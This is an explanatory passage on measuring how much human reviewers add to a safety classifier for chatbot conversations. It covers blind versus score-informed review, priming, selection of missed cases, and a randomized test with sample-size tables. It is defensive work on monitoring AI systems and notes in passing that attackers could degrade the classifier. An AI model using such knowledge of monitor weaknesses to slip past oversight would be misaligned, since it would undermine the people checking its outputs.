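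Suppose a classifier misses 100 harmful conversations and each of two blind reviewers would catch 40 of them, with 19 caught by both. If the company relies on a single reviewer, 60 are still missed, so the credit is 1.7 (100/60). If both reviewers must agree before the company acts, 81 are still missed and the credit falls to 1.2. If either reviewer's finding is enough, only 39 are still missed and the credit rises to 2.6, but there are more false alarms.

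The combined accuracy of reviewer and classifier is the right measure when a company is deciding whether to ban a flagged user, since wrongful bans and missed violations both count. It also suits a safety argument based on the total number of violations the whole system misses. Independence matters when a safety argument depends on reviewers separately catching what the classifier misses, or when human labels will be used to grade the classifier. It also gives some protection if the classifier gets worse. According to the table, the AI's advice helps on average only if the AI is right in about half of cases or more, and attackers or a faulty update could push its accuracy below that.

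A company can get some of the benefits of both blind review and classifier scores by having reviewers record a verdict before they see the score. Reviewers could then add a violation on their own, but would need a colleague's agreement to withdraw one. This rule would keep the violations they found blind and let them add others using the score, though it would probably increase false alarms and would need its own trial.

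### A test that separates the three links

One randomized test could show how much selection, priming and shared difficulty each reduce the credit.

1. **Build a mixed sample.** It should contain flagged and unflagged conversations, mostly harmless, and as many of the classifier's misses as the company can find. At the rate in the earlier chatbot example, 100 misses would take about 10 million randomly chosen conversations, so most will have to come from user reports, investigations and testers. The company should report results for each source separately, because a threat that a user noticed may be easier for people than one that nobody did.
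2. **Assign cases at random.** Half go to reviewers who see the classifier's output and half to reviewers who don't. The cases should arrive in the ordinary queue, at the ordinary pace, and any real danger must get an immediate response whichever group it falls in.
3. **Settle the right answers separately.** Experts with more time and the full account history decide which cases were harmful. They should see neither the score nor the reviewers' verdicts.
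4. **Count human misses on the classifier's misses.** The false alarms in each group need counting too, since a reviewer who calls everything harmful never misses.

The number of classifier misses in the sample determines how precise the result is. If reviewers also miss 40 percent of them, the credit is 2.5, and the next table shows the range of credits consistent with the data at 95 percent confidence.

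| Classifier misses that reviewers read | Missed by reviewers | Range for the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 1.6 to 4.6 |
| 50 | 20 | 1.9 to 3.6 |
| 100 | 40 | 2.0 to 3.2 |
| 400 | 160 | 2.2 to 2.8 |

About 100 classifier misses give a usable estimate of the human miss rate for one group of reviewers. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between blind and informed review, a test needs about 100 misses in each group if priming raises the human miss rate from 40 to 60 percent, and nearly 400 in each if it raises the rate only to 50 percent. Asking ten people to read each of 20 misses would produce 200 verdicts but is a poor substitute, because readers will often misjudge the same conversations.

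Suppose reviewers in the test catch 80 percent of harmful conversations in general, 60 percent of the classifier's misses when they work blind, and 40 percent when they see its output. Suppose also that company records show two thirds of the misses normally reach a reviewer. The general catch rate suggests a credit of 5. Shared difficulty lowers it to 2.5, priming by the classifier's output lowers it to 1.7, and selection of which misses get reviewed lowers it to 1.4. Hiding the score would raise the credit to 1.7, as would sending every miss to a reviewer who still sees the score. Doing both would raise it to 2.5. A higher credit would require better evidence or a classifier that fails on different cases.
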